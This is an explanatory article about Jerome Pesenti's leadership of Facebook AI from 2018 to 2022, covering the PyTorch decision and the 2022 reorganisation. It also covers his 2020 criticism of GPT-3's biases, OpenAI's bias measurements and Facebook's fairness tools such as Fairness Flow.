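# Jerome Pesenti at Facebook AI: leadership and public statements on bias, safety and scaling, 2018 to 2022

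## What did Jerome Pesenti run at Facebook, and why did the job end in 2022?

Jerome Pesenti is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who was vice president of AI at Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) from January 2018 to June 2022. He oversaw both the company's AI research lab and the engineers who put machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) into products such as News Feed and Instagram. While responsible for what these systems cost and what they did, he took public positions on biased language models, the rising cost of large AI systems and how far off human-level AI was.

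Pesenti came to Facebook from business. According to Aiello's *Facebook hires the scientist who helped build IBM Watson*, Pesenti co-founded Vivisimo, which IBM bought, and then led the development of Watson, IBM's commercial AI platform. In a late 2022 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*, Pesenti described the IBM work as packaging speech and conversation software into cloud services, on a cloud less robust than Amazon's or Microsoft's. After IBM, Pesenti was co-chief executive of BenevolentAI, a British startup that uses machine learning to look for new drugs.

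### A new post over two groups

At the start of 2018 Facebook had two AI groups. Facebook AI Research (FAIR) did fundamental research. Yann LeCun, who had developed the kind of neural network that became standard for recognising images, founded it in 2013 at Mark Zuckerberg's invitation. Applied Machine Learning (AML), led by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, put machine learning into Facebook's products. Both groups reported to the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, but LeCun told Quartz that Schroepfer no longer had time for them. So Facebook appointed one executive to run both groups and report to Schroepfer.

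LeCun took the title of chief AI scientist and kept control of FAIR's research direction. Day-to-day operations went to Pesenti.

Pesenti "is not replacing me as director of FAIR," LeCun wrote in a Facebook post that City A.M.'s *Facebook hires Jerome Pesenti, an expert from UK startup BenevolentAI* quoted at length. LeCun wrote that the vice presidency was new and that FAIR remained a separate entity with its own management. He had become chief scientist several months earlier. But Quartz wrote that Facebook had replaced LeCun, and Frier (2018), in *Facebook Names Former IBM Watson Executive as Head of AI Group*, wrote that Pesenti "will succeed" him.

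Both versions are partly right. A Facebook spokesman confirmed to CNBC that the post was new, but also said LeCun was leaving the job of FAIR director. Schroepfer described Pesenti as handling daily management across AML and FAIR. Quartz listed LeCun among the people who would report to Pesenti, while Aiello listed only "several leaders" from FAIR and the head of AML. Most likely, Pesenti took charge of FAIR's people and operations while LeCun stayed in charge of its science. If so, Pesenti deserves only part of the credit for FAIR's discoveries in those years.

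Facebook reorganized AML at the same time. Much of its staff had been working with the infrastructure division to make translation, photo tagging and ranking run fast enough. Those engineers now joined that division, and the people who stayed in AML were to work more closely with FAIR on long-term projects. Frier took the hire as a sign that Facebook wanted to apply more of its research, for instance to find and remove photos and videos that broke its rules before users complained.

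### What the central organisation did

By mid-2020 Pesenti's group had three parts, he told the investor Matt Turck (Turck, in *Facebook as an AI company*). One worked with product teams on moderation, on the ranking of posts and advertisements, and on newer areas such as shopping and augmented reality. Another built software tools for Facebook and for outside programmers. The third did research, with FAIR working on fundamental research and a separate team on applied research.

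The main reason to keep all this in one place was that very different products could share the same expensive components. Facebook had about 30,000 human moderators in 2020 and billions of items a day to check, so software had to do most of the flagging. Pesenti's group used a language model named XLM-R, which was trained on about a hundred languages at once. Engineers then trained it further for particular jobs, such as spotting hate speech or bullying. A team responsible for one feature in one app would have had little reason to build a hundred-language model, but once a central group had built it, many teams could use it. Similarly, when outside fact-checkers flagged a post as misleading, a similarity system searched for other copies, including altered ones, so one human judgement could cover many posts.

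Pesenti later told Weights & Biases that AI acted first on more than 95% of the hate speech and bullying that Facebook dealt with, and that hate speech on the platform had fallen to about a third of its earlier level. He cautioned that the average for the whole platform can improve while people writing in a particular language in a particular country notice no difference.

Pesenti said that better advertising and recommendation models earned back his organisation's entire budget several times over. He also called it "kind of disappointing" that advertising was AI's most successful application so far.

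Pesenti told Turck that more of Facebook's machine-learning engineers worked outside the organisation than inside it, although most of the AI research happened inside.

The size of Pesenti's organization is uncertain. In January 2018 Quartz put FAIR's staff at roughly 100, while Telecompaper's *Facebook hires IBM exec to lead AI research division* (2018), a summary of the Quartz story, put it at 130. When Turck suggested in 2020 that FAIR had 300 researchers in eight offices, Pesenti declined to give a number but said that was about right. After leaving, Pesenti said the whole team had reached "a few thousand people". That total isn't comparable with the 100 or 130, because the early counts leave out AML. FAIR alone seems to have roughly tripled in his first two and a half years.

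### The PyTorch decision

In an interview with FinSMEs (2023), Pesenti listed PyTorch first among Meta AI's main contributions in those years, ahead of content moderation, the models behind advertising and FAIR's research. PyTorch is a framework, a software library that engineers use to build and train neural networks. A company's choice of framework affects nearly every model it makes, and switching later is slow and expensive.

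In early 2018 Facebook was using two machine-learning frameworks. Researchers worked in PyTorch, products ran finished models in Caffe2, and a format called ONNX carried models from one to the other. The company had settled on this arrangement about two months before Pesenti arrived. He thought it was a hack and "a non-decision", and he broke the usual rule that a new executive should not make big decisions early.

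Pesenti let the team choose the framework, but told them to pick only one, and one that programmers outside Facebook would also use. He reasoned that a company with a tool nobody else wants has to maintain it alone while the rest of the field moves on. His example was Facebook's own attachment to the programming languages PHP and Hack.

The team had three candidates. Caffe2 was losing its outside users, as the team admitted. PyTorch was gaining them quickly but was not ready for production. TensorFlow, Google's framework, had both the users and the production tools, so it was the safe choice by the test Pesenti had set. The team still recommended PyTorch, arguing that its design was better because it allowed more dynamic graphs. TensorFlow at that time normally required programmers to lay out the whole computation before running any of it. PyTorch builds the computation as the program runs,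 so a researcher can alter a network with ordinary code and see the result immediately. The team believed they could bring PyTorch up to production standard, and Facebook chose it on that basis.

Pesenti had some reason to trust them. At an earlier startup, his engineers had agreed on a single framework, which he remembered as TensorFlow, and about six months later they insisted on moving to PyTorch.

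The bet left the PyTorch developers with two conflicting goals. They had to keep the software small and pleasant to use so that outside researchers stayed happy, but they also had to make it reliable enough to run Facebook, work that tends to bloat software. And they had to keep up with research. When the field took up the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, PyTorch needed fast versions of the operations Transformers use, or researchers would have dropped it.

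Over the next four years Facebook moved almost everything from Caffe2 to PyTorch. Lukas Biewald, who interviewed Pesenti for Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning engineers, said the company had seen PyTorch overtake TensorFlow from well behind in its own logs. Facebook did not solve the problem of tools for deploying, monitoring and updating models in Pesenti's time, as he openly acknowledged.

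This is Pesenti's own account, given after the fact, and it is flattering. But the outcome is easy to check, and Pesenti does not claim too much. PyTorch existed before 2018, and he credited its appeal to its designers, Soumith Chintala in particular. Pesenti refused to run two frameworks and then accepted a riskier answer than the question seemed to invite. Only somebody with authority over both research and production could have done that, so the decision is also about the best argument for having had a central AI organisation.

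### The reorganisation of June 2022

On 2 June 2022 Meta broke up that organisation. Andrew Bosworth, by then chief technology officer, announced the change in a company post, *Building with AI across all of Meta* (Meta (2022)). He said a central group had given the company leverage in some areas but had found it hard to integrate its work deeply enough into products. A central team can build a good model that still needs more work than the product team can manage before it is useful. Under the new plan, product groups would own their AI systems, provided they also invested in advancing the technology rather than only maintaining what they had.

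| Unit | What it worked on | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Fairness, transparency and governance of AI systems | Social Impact team |
| AI for Product | User protection, recommendations, advertising, commerce | Product engineering |
| AI4AR | AI for augmented reality | The XR (extended reality) team in Reality Labs, the headset division |
| FAIR | Fundamental research | Reality Labs Research, with its mission unchanged |

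Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's leaders, was also to head a new group of AI leaders from across the company that would review the company's AI progress. Bosworth named AI Platform as another part of the old organisation but did not say where it would move.

Two of these moves fit the stated reason well, because AI for Product and AI4AR went to the people who built the products they worked on. The other two fit it less well. FAIR joined a division that made headsets and did not work on News Feed. The Responsible AI team joined Social Impact, which built tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platform, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Social Impact did not run the ranking or advertising models whose biases the team was supposed to reduce.

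The same article attributed the change to a common pattern. A central team can set standards and share what it learns while a technology is new, but business units hire their own specialists and want control once it matures. Microsoft had also moved its AI units closer to its products. The shift had started early at Facebook, since most machine-learning engineers already worked outside Pesenti's group in 2020.

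The plan was largely Pesenti's own. Bosworth wrote that Pesenti had identified the problem and spent several months putting together a plan to fix it, and Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* reported that he "helped design the new structure". Pesenti would stay for the early part of the transition and leave in mid-June. Neither account explains why he had no place in the new structure. The simplest explanation is that his job was to run a central organisation that no longer existed.

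None of these accounts links Pesenti's departure to a dispute over safety or bias. Axios noted that the change was unrelated to the resignation of Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer, a day earlier. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* recalled the company's recent scandals, including a former product manager's leak in 2021 of internal documents about harm from its recommendation algorithm, but did not tie Pesenti's exit to them. A farewell post from a chief technology officer is unlikely to mention a quarrel, so Pesenti's later interviews are better evidence. In late 2022 Pesenti spoke freely about Meta, comparing the price it had paid for Nvidia's chips to a racket, but gave no hint of a dispute over safety. Pesenti instead mentioned ten years of managing people and a wish to write code again.

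Pesenti expressed mild dissatisfaction with the work, telling Fore and Suarez (2023), in *Meta's top AI executive left the company for the world of edtech*, that AI had been very good for Meta's bottom line but that "the jury's still out" on whether it made people's lives better. Pesenti's wish to do something more clearly useful had grown partly during the pandemic. Pesenti later founded Sizzle AI, which makes an AI tutor, and became chief technology officer of the college startup Campus when it bought Sizzle in 2025 (People of Color in Tech, *Black-Owned College Startup Campus Acquires Ex-Meta Chief's AI Platform*, 2025).

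### What became of the teams

The Responsible AI team lasted less than a year and a half outside the central organisation before Meta broke it up in November 2023. According to International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, the team dated from 2019 and had little autonomy, and layoffs had already reduced it to "a shell of a team". Verdict reported that most of its members went to the generative AI group Meta had formed in February 2023, and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. They may, but people who check models from inside the group that ships them have less independence than a separate team.

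Meta also had trouble with safety staffing later. In June 2026 it hired people from Virtue AI, an AI security startup, and let them go about four months later. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that a spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said Meta's labs remained focused on safety and alignment.

FAIR did better, at least for a while. Many of its researchers left because of the move into Reality Labs, but in 2023 the lab was central to Meta's comeback in generative AI, and by April 2025 it had around 1,000 employees (Fortune (2025)). Pineau, who had directed it since 2023, announced that month that she would leave.

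Meta centralised its AI work again in June 2025. Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the company's first chief AI officer, and put the foundation-model, product and FAIR teams all inside it, according to an internal memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. After three years, this restored something like the arrangement that Pesenti's plan had broken up. The reversal suggests that the case for moving AI into the product groups was weaker, or shorter-lived, than Bosworth made it sound. It doesn't prove the 2022 plan wrong, because the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 had changed what Meta wanted from its AI teams.

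FAIR has a modest place in the new structure. It became one of four teams that August, with Rob Fergus in charge of its long-term research (Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*). In October 2025 Meta cut 600 jobs across FAIR and its other AI divisions but spared TBD Lab, the new group that builds its main language models (Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions*). Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun told colleagues the following month that he planned to leave. He has since founded a company, AMI Labs. Fergus still runs FAIR's research.

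## What did Pesenti say about GPT-3 in 2020, and was the criticism right?

On 11 June 2020, when Pesenti had been at Facebook for two and a half years, the San Francisco AI company OpenAI opened a trial of GPT-3 to outside programmers. GPT-3 is a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict, and so generate, text. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Programmers whom OpenAI admitted to the trial could send the model text over the internet and get a continuation back. On 18 July Pesenti wrote on Twitter that GPT-3 was unsafe.

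### How a language model comes to repeat prejudice

Training a language model means showing it a stretch of text, having it assign a probability to every word that could come next, and then adjusting its parameters so that the real next word becomes a little more probable. This procedure doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones, or decent ones from cruel ones. If people online write "she" after "the nurse said that" far more often than "he", a model that reproduces this pattern predicts better than one that doesn't. The same is true of slurs and old slanders about Jews, so in that sense prejudice in the output is a sign that the training worked.

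The software writes by drawing the next word from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A long, specific prompt narrows what can plausibly follow, but a one-word prompt hardly does, so the result depends heavily on what people online tend to write near that word.

GPT-3 learned from a large scrape of the web called Common Crawl, plus other web pages, Wikipedia and books. VentureBeat put the total at about a trillion words. The linguist Emily Bender told the outlet that relying on data sets too large for people to check was a fundamental problem with the approach. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the model, acknowledges that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases".

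### The post of 18 July 2020

A developer named Sushant Kumar had used GPT-3 to build Thoughts, a web app that turned a single word into a tweet. Pesenti posted the tweets it produced from the words "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust". VentureBeat described the results as a rash of negative statements about Black people, Jewish people and women. In the post, which AIhub reproduced in full, Pesenti called GPT-3 "surprising and creative" but "unsafe due to harmful biases". He asked for more progress on responsible AI before anyone put text-generating models into production. The AI Incident Database later listed the episode as *Incident 222*, with Pesenti's post as the only report.

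Kumar objected that Pesenti had hand-picked the tweets. According to *A Complete Overview of GPT-3*, which quotes parts of the exchange, Pesenti agreed but replied that it should not be "this easy to generate racist and sexist outputs", especially from neutral prompts. In a longer thread, he defended cherry-picking as a valid way to expose harmful output. Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* quotes his statement in the thread that GPT-3 can "easily output toxic language that propagates harmful biases".

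Some people answered that GPT-3 was only copying humans. Pesenti replied that developers can make a "deliberate choice" about which humans a model learns from and which voices it amplifies. I think this is the best argument in the thread.

The web represents some people more than others, so a company that trains a model on it is choosing to give some people's writing more weight. Developers can choose sources and filters, but they can't select each sentence in a trillion words. Bender said that all data sets have some bias and that even careful ones carry subtler forms of it, though good practice could reduce the problem. Better choices would therefore have made OpenAI's model less prejudiced, but would not have removed all its prejudice.

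Other researchers made similar complaints. Weeks earlier, Anima Anandkumar had written that GPT-2 produced "shockingly racist and sexist paragraphs without any cherry picking", as Dynamically Typed's *#42* recorded. In August, Abubakar Abid posted that it was shockingly hard to get GPT-3 to write about Muslims without bringing in violence.

### What OpenAI had already measured

OpenAI had published its own bias tests in May, about seven weeks before Pesenti's post. They covered gender, race and religion, and the researchers called them preliminary.

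To test for gender bias, the researchers gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probability that the next word would be male, such as "man" or "male", with the probability that it would be female. The male word was more likely for 83% of the occupations. Male words were much more likely for legislators, bankers and sheriffs, while female words were more likely for midwives, nurses and housekeepers. The researchers then averaged log(P(female word) / P(male word)) across all the occupations. An average of zero would mean no lean toward either gender, and a negative average means a lean toward male words.

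| Opening | Average log ratio | Male word likelier by a factor of about (natural logs assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| "The [occupation] was a" | −1.11 | 3.0 |
| "The competent [occupation] was a" | −2.14 | 8.5 |
| "The incompetent [occupation] was a" | −1.15 | 3.2 |

The middle row is the most informative because describing the worker as "competent" nearly tripled the male lean, while "incompetent" barely changed it. If the model merely reflected who holds which job, adding "competent" would probably have had little effect.

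The researchers also had the model complete prompts such as "She was very" 800 times each and counted the descriptive words. "Beautiful" appeared 158 times with female pronouns and "gorgeous" 28 times, compared with an average of about 24 for all the words counted for women. The words that leaned male were more varied and included "large", "lazy" and "jolly".

For race, the researchers generated 800 samples from each of several prompts, such as "The [race] man was very", and scored the words that appeared with each race from −100 to 100 ("wretched" scores −87.5 and "wonderfulness" 100). Across seven models of different sizes, "Asian" ranked highest in three and "Black" ranked lowest in five. The method is crude, as the researchers acknowledged. The prompts made race the subject, and a passage condemning slavery contains many negative words without being hostile to Black people. The same caution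 applies to Pesenti's Holocaust prompt, since almost any honest tweet about the Holocaust is grim.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, tested the model for religious bias by having it complete openings such as "Christians are". In its completions, "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions, and "terrorism" was among the ten most favoured words for Islam. The ten most favoured words for Judaism included "racists" and "smartest".

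These tests only partly support Axios's report that GPT-3 seemed less prone to bias than smaller models. The racial differences narrowed only marginally as models grew. The better evidence came from a pronoun test, in which the model had to work out, for example, whether "she" meant an advisor or the person seeking advice. The largest model got 64.17% right overall, the best score of any size. When the pronoun referred to the person named by occupation, the largest model scored 81.7% with female pronouns and 76.7% with male ones. The second-largest scored 60% on both, and every smaller model did better with male pronouns.

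But those sentences have a right answer, so a model that understands them better can rely less on stereotypes to work out who "she" is. Better comprehension may not help when somebody types "women" into a tweet generator, because that prompt has no right answer.

### How much can a few bad tweets prove?

Pesenti was right about cherry-picking, up to a point. One hateful tweet proves that the system can write hateful tweets. The blogger Gwern Branwen, who defended GPT-3 against critics of its intelligence, argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, and the same logic applies to prejudice.

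"This easy" is a claim about frequency, though, and chosen examples are weak evidence of frequency without a count of the tries it took to find them. Suppose one tweet in a thousand is hateful. Someone who reads a hundred has roughly a 10% chance of seeing one. If Pesenti found several within a few minutes, the true rate was probably much higher, but the surviving parts of the thread don't include a count. Even one in a thousand could be too many, because an app that writes 100,000 tweets a day would publish about 100 hateful ones.

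A model could also have a low overall rate of abusive output and still produce it whenever a prompt mentions a particular group, because most prompts have nothing to do with Jews or women. The useful figure is the rate for prompts about each group, compared with the rate for similar prompts about other groups.

It is also unclear how much of the fault lay with the model. Programmers steer GPT-3 by giving it some text to imitate, and Kumar's app probably wrapped each word in text of its own. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) found that the choice and order of examples in the prompt affect bias. It compared GPT-3's accuracy on sentences that fit gender stereotypes about jobs with its accuracy on sentences that defied them. A balanced mix of both kinds of example in the prompt shrank the gap most, and shuffling the examples worked better than leaving one kind until the end. OpenAI still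 deserves criticism, because a product that produces bigoted text when its instructions are badly worded isn't ready for hobbyists.

Better evidence came in September 2020, when Vanian (2020) reported on a study from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, which found that language models were prone to producing racist, sexist and otherwise toxic text. The study tested GPT-2, but the researchers said the finding applied to nearly every popular language model. A Princeton University lecture on the toxicity of language models describes the kind of test that Pesenti's post lacked, which uses a set of 100,000 sentence openings, each with a toxicity score, that researchers can run through any model. Even harmless openings led to toxic text.

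Stanford researchers asked GPT-3 medical questions about pain and found it was 3.6% more likely to refuse treatment when the patient was Black, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). This result is far less shocking than a tweet about the Holocaust, but it is closer to real harm and much more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

### Altman's reply

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 22 July. He accepted the concern about bias and offered several safeguards. Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* quotes most of them.

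Altman first said that OpenAI was starting with a beta, a limited trial. This was true and a fair answer to the suggestion that OpenAI had released the model too early. He added, pointedly for a reply to a Facebook executive, that OpenAI did "not (yet) have a service in production for billions of users" and wanted to learn before it had one.

The second safeguard was a safety review before apps could go live. The reply is weaker here, because Thoughts already had a public web address and Pesenti had linked to it. Either nobody had reviewed the app, or it had passed review, or OpenAI did not count a public website as live.

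Altman also said that OpenAI had introduced a toxicity filter, which was on by default. A spokesperson confirmed to VentureBeat that the company was applying such filters but declined to say what they might accomplish. VentureBeat later reported that OpenAI hoped they would catch antisemitic text while letting through neutral text about Judaism. A filter like that might well have stopped the tweets in Pesenti's post, but it could not address the gender bias that OpenAI had measured in occupations, because no single sentence about a male banker is toxic and the bias appears only across thousands of such sentences.

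Finally, Altman argued, correctly, that OpenAI would lose these controls if it published the model. OpenAI had promised to cut off uses such as harassment and spam, according to *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, and no company can cut off a model that people have already downloaded. But Pesenti's post had asked for progress before production, not for open release.

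OpenAI's record shows no consistent standard for how much evidence it should take to hold a model back. In 2019 it withheld GPT-2 because of its potential for abuse, then released it nine months later after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse". It offered the much larger GPT-3 to customers within two weeks of announcing it. VentureBeat noted that the timing fitted OpenAI's turn towards commercial business, and Bender saw no difference in kind between the two models' risks.

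A sensible standard would depend on whether the developer can undo the release. A small trial that OpenAI could shut down at any moment needed only modest evidence of safety, and outside users' experience was a way to find faults. Putting the model into a product for the general public needed measured rates of harm for each group with the filter on, and OpenAI had published none. By that standard, Altman was entitled to run the beta, and Pesenti was right about production. The programmer Max Woolf reached a similar view of production because of the quality of the model's output. On the day of Pesenti's post, Willison (2020) quoted Woolf's estimate that 60–70% of his GPT-3 tweets were unusable as comedy.

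### The same complaint in 2022

By December 2022 Pesenti had left Meta and was more impressed by large models. He told Weights & Biases that the progress had blown him away. But his objection had broadened, and bias was now the second of two problems.

The first was control. Pesenti said that these models often return something other than what the user asked for, that careful prompting was too unreliable to build software on, and that developers needed a stronger guarantee of the output. This includes his 2020 complaint, because a developer who cannot predict a model's output cannot promise that it will be free of abuse.

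Pesenti illustrated bias with image generators, which draw pictures from written descriptions. He invited listeners to type "CEO", "assistant", "fast food worker" or "banker" and guess what they would get. He said the result was "extreme bias" every time, and that using such a system in production would be terrible. As in 2020, he gave an impression without a count. But the examples were better chosen, because they concerned ordinary jobs, anyone could repeat the test, and the fault lay in the pattern of results, which a toxicity filter would miss.

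In the same interview Pesenti called himself a huge proponent of open models, praising Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, and mentioning Meta's own language model OPT-175B. This is in tension with the warnings about bias, given Altman's point that a model's maker can't control it once it is published. The two positions are compatible if releasing a model for study differs from putting it into a product. In practice the difference is small, because anyone who downloads a model can build a product with it.

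### Bias in later models

Since GPT-3, developers have come to rely on learning from human feedback to make models more helpful and less harmful. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited a widely used collection of these comparisons. A June 2025 revision of the paper still says it is unclear how good the feedback is and how well it works as a safety measure.

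Measurements on newer models suggest that bias has become harder to summarise. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) compared how Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, treated pairs of religious groups across five kinds of task, including debates, CVs and advice. A score of zero means equal treatment, and the sign shows which group the model favoured. For Christians and Jews, the model favoured one group in a general debate (+0.32) and the other in CVs (−0.88). For Christians and Muslims, the score was close to zero in the debate (+0.04) but +0.44 in problem solving. A test that used only one of these tasks would have been misleading. A small model from 2024 is also a poor guide to the largest systems of late 2026.

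Researchers are still working out how to measure bias. *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (2025) concerns free-text answers, which are the kind of output Pesenti complained about and the hardest to score automatically. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) deals with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. It treats their fairness as dependent on both what the model learned in training and how the software samples the text. If so, two companies could run the same model with different settings and get different amounts of bias, and a single score published with the model would not show how much bias each company's users will see.

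## What did Facebook AI do about bias in its own systems under Pesenti?

In July 2019, Pesenti told a VentureBeat conference that bias typically comes from data sets rather than from the people who build AI systems. Facebook already had an example in Portal, its video-calling device, whose Smart Camera keeps people in the frame. VentureBeat reported that Lade Obamehinti, a business lead in the augmented and virtual reality division, had found that the camera didn't work on people with darker skin, including her. She set up an Inclusive AI programme in 2018 as a result, and Facebook was using it internally to check products for bias.

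A shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training data may well have caused the fault, which would fit Pesenti's view. But the person who caught it was someone the camera failed on. A team is likely to miss a gap in its data that affects none of its members, so the team's makeup affects which faults it finds.

Hiring at FAIR was therefore a technical matter as well as a moral one. In 2019, Mutale Nkonde, a fellow at the research institute Data & Society, counted 146 employees there, none of them of African descent. Facebook published company-wide diversity figures the same week but none for FAIR. Pesenti said the situation was "still very far from where we ought to be".

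### The dispute between LeCun and Gebru

In June 2020, researchers at Duke University released PULSE, software that turns a pixelated photo of a face into a sharp one. Many sharp faces can shrink to the same pixelated image, so the software's output is only one of the possible matches. It produced a white man's face from a pixelated photo of Barack Obama.

LeCun commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, who co-led AI ethics at Google and had helped demonstrate race and gender bias in facial recognition, replied that bias does not come only from data, and that fairness also depends on what people build the technology for and whom they use it against. LeCun answered in 17 tweets that his claim about data concerned PULSE, not every system. He ended by advising Gebru not to get emotional, which many women in the field found sexist.

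After nearly a week, Pesenti apologised for how the conversation had escalated and said it was important to listen to people who had experienced racial injustice. He also promised change and education at Facebook AI but gave no specifics, as VentureBeat pointed out in a column highly critical of LeCun.

LeCun's explanation was reasonable for PULSE, whose training photos showed far more white people than Black people, but training data doesn't account for all bias. *Fairness On The Ground*, a later paper by Facebook's own researchers (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), describes a healthcare algorithm that predicted what patients would cost and used the result as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients tended to cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm understated their needs. This could have happened even with complete and accurate cost records, because the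 mistake was to predict cost instead of illness.

Three weeks after the apology, Pesenti argued in the GPT-3 thread that developers choose which humans a model learns from. That is closer to Gebru's view than to what he said in 2019.

### The five pillars

In June 2021 Facebook (2021) grouped its work on responsible AI under five "pillars", influenced by principles from the European Commission's expert group and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Responsible AI team shared this work with other parts of the company.

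| Pillar | In place by June 2021 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | Company-wide privacy reviews; face recognition only for people who switched it on | A single platform for all AI systems |
| Fairness and inclusion | Fairness Flow, a set of tools for measuring bias; expert advice for product teams | Fairness goals for every product team |
| Robustness and safety | A "red team" that attacked Facebook's own moderation systems to find weaknesses | Tools for simulating such attacks |
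| Transparency and control | Explanations of why a user sees a post or advertisement; an option to turn off News Feed personalisation | Model cards (standard descriptions of a model) for all Instagram models by the end of 2022 |
| Accountability and governance | Human review of many disputed removals; an Oversight Board with binding rulings | An impact assessment designed for AI |

Facebook had also worked on the Portal camera's accuracy across skin tones, and it released 45,000 videos that outside researchers could use to run similar checks on their own models. Product teams in Pesenti's organisation were only beginning to adopt fairness goals, and the rest of the company was to follow "eventually".

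### How Fairness Flow works

In 2018 Facebook launched Fairness Flow, a software library. An engineer gives it a model's predictions, the correct answers (called labels) and each person's group, such as an age band or gender, and it calculates how well the model performs for each group. Facebook (2021) explained in a March post that the tool checks for two kinds of bias. Model bias means that a model consistently over- or underestimates something for one group, or that its predictions for that group follow a different standard. Label bias means that the people who supplied the labels applied inconsistent standards.

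Comparing error rates, the obvious test for bias, can mislead. Bakalar and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who must decide which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor considers a missed cancer four times as bad as needless treatment. If a patient's chance of having cancer is p, and needless treatment counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 − p with treatment and 4p without it. The two are equal at p = 0.2, so the doctor should treat everyone whose risk is above 20%. More generally, if a missed case is c times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + c).

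| Chance of cancer | Women (number with cancer) | Men (number with cancer) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | Don't treat |
| About 16% | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | Don't treat |
| 25% | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Treat |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Treat |

The doctor misses two of the nine cancers among women (22%) and three of the seven among men (43%). The rule is the same for everybody, but the result looks unfair to men because a larger share of the men with cancer happen to fall below the line. The doctor could lower the men's miss rate by treating the 12 men in the second row, which would catch two more cancers but put ten healthy men through chemotherapy. By the doctor's own weights, that would do ten units of harm to prevent eight.

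So Facebook's researchers preferred to look at the threshold. If a model removes posts for bullying, they would check what share of the posts it only just removes really are bullying. If the share is the same for both groups, the model applies one standard to them. If it differs, an engineer can work out what values the system is in effect applying. A doctor who treated men from the second row down, but women only from the third, would be counting a missed cancer as five times as bad as a false alarm for men and three times as bad for women. There might be a good reason for that difference, but someone should have chosen it deliberately.

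Checking human labellers is harder because they give only a yes or no. Fairness Flow compares their answers with experts' answers and borrows a model from psychology called signal detection theory. It assumes that a labeller forms an impression of how bad a post is and reports it if the impression passes a private cut-off. The labeller's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) then yield two numbers:

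t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) and d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, t is the cut-off, and d′ measures how easily the labeller tells bad posts from harmless ones. The values of t and d′, with the share of posts that actually break the rules, give the standard the labeller applies to each group.

### What it could not detect

These methods check whether a system applies its rules evenly, so they cannot find a rule that is itself unfair. If a bullying policy left out a kind of abuse that mostly affected one group, a model could enforce the policy perfectly and pass. Bakalar and colleagues treat the fairness of the rules as a matter for the people who design products and policies. The methods also assume the experts' labels are correct. A low d′ for one group's posts could mean that those posts are hard to judge, or that labellers care less about getting them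 right.

Facebook's work on bias had a serious gap in data on race. Bakalar and colleagues write that internet platforms rarely collect or infer race, and that Facebook sometimes lacked the data for a fairness analysis. But MIT Technology Review reported that race was among some 200 traits, partly estimated by models, that Facebook attached to its users. An estimate made for one purpose may not be accurate or acceptable for another, but the company evidently knew more about its users' race than the paper implies.

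Under a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta later built a firmer check on bias than its voluntary programme had produced. The system compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the audience the advertiser selected. According to Meta (2023), it adjusts delivery if the two groups differ widely in age, gender or race. It estimates race in aggregate from surnames and locations.

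Bakalar and colleagues also had no established method for systems that make more complicated decisions than yes or no, or for several models that affect one another. Much of News Feed, where models rank posts for each user, falls into these categories.

Even where Fairness Flow worked, teams could ignore it. Facebook acknowledged in March 2021 that use of the tool was optional.

### Did work on bias displace work on misinformation?

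That same month, in the MIT Technology Review investigation *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Hao (2021) accused Facebook of assigning its Responsible AI team to the wrong problem. Quiñonero Candela, the former head of AML, had started the team in April 2018 to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. One early proposal was to reduce polarisation by hiding comments with extreme views by default. In August 2018, Donald Trump accused social media companies of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela, and bias became the team's top priority.

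Facebook had plenty of bias work to do, because it was running thousands of models and had measured almost none of them for bias. But its ranking models kept promoting whatever held people's attention, and a 2016 internal presentation had attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to Facebook's own recommendations. A former researcher told Hao that "study after study" had linked models that maximise engagement to polarisation. The Responsible AI team had no mandate to change those models. Hao went through Facebook's list of its other projects in this area and found no team with that mandate.

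Facebook denied that it had chosen to focus on bias to protect its growth or head off regulation. A spokesperson said the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do" and that work on misinformation was spread among the teams that knew each part of the platform. Schroepfer had earlier told Hao that Facebook's practice was to create a dedicated team for an important, ill-defined problem.

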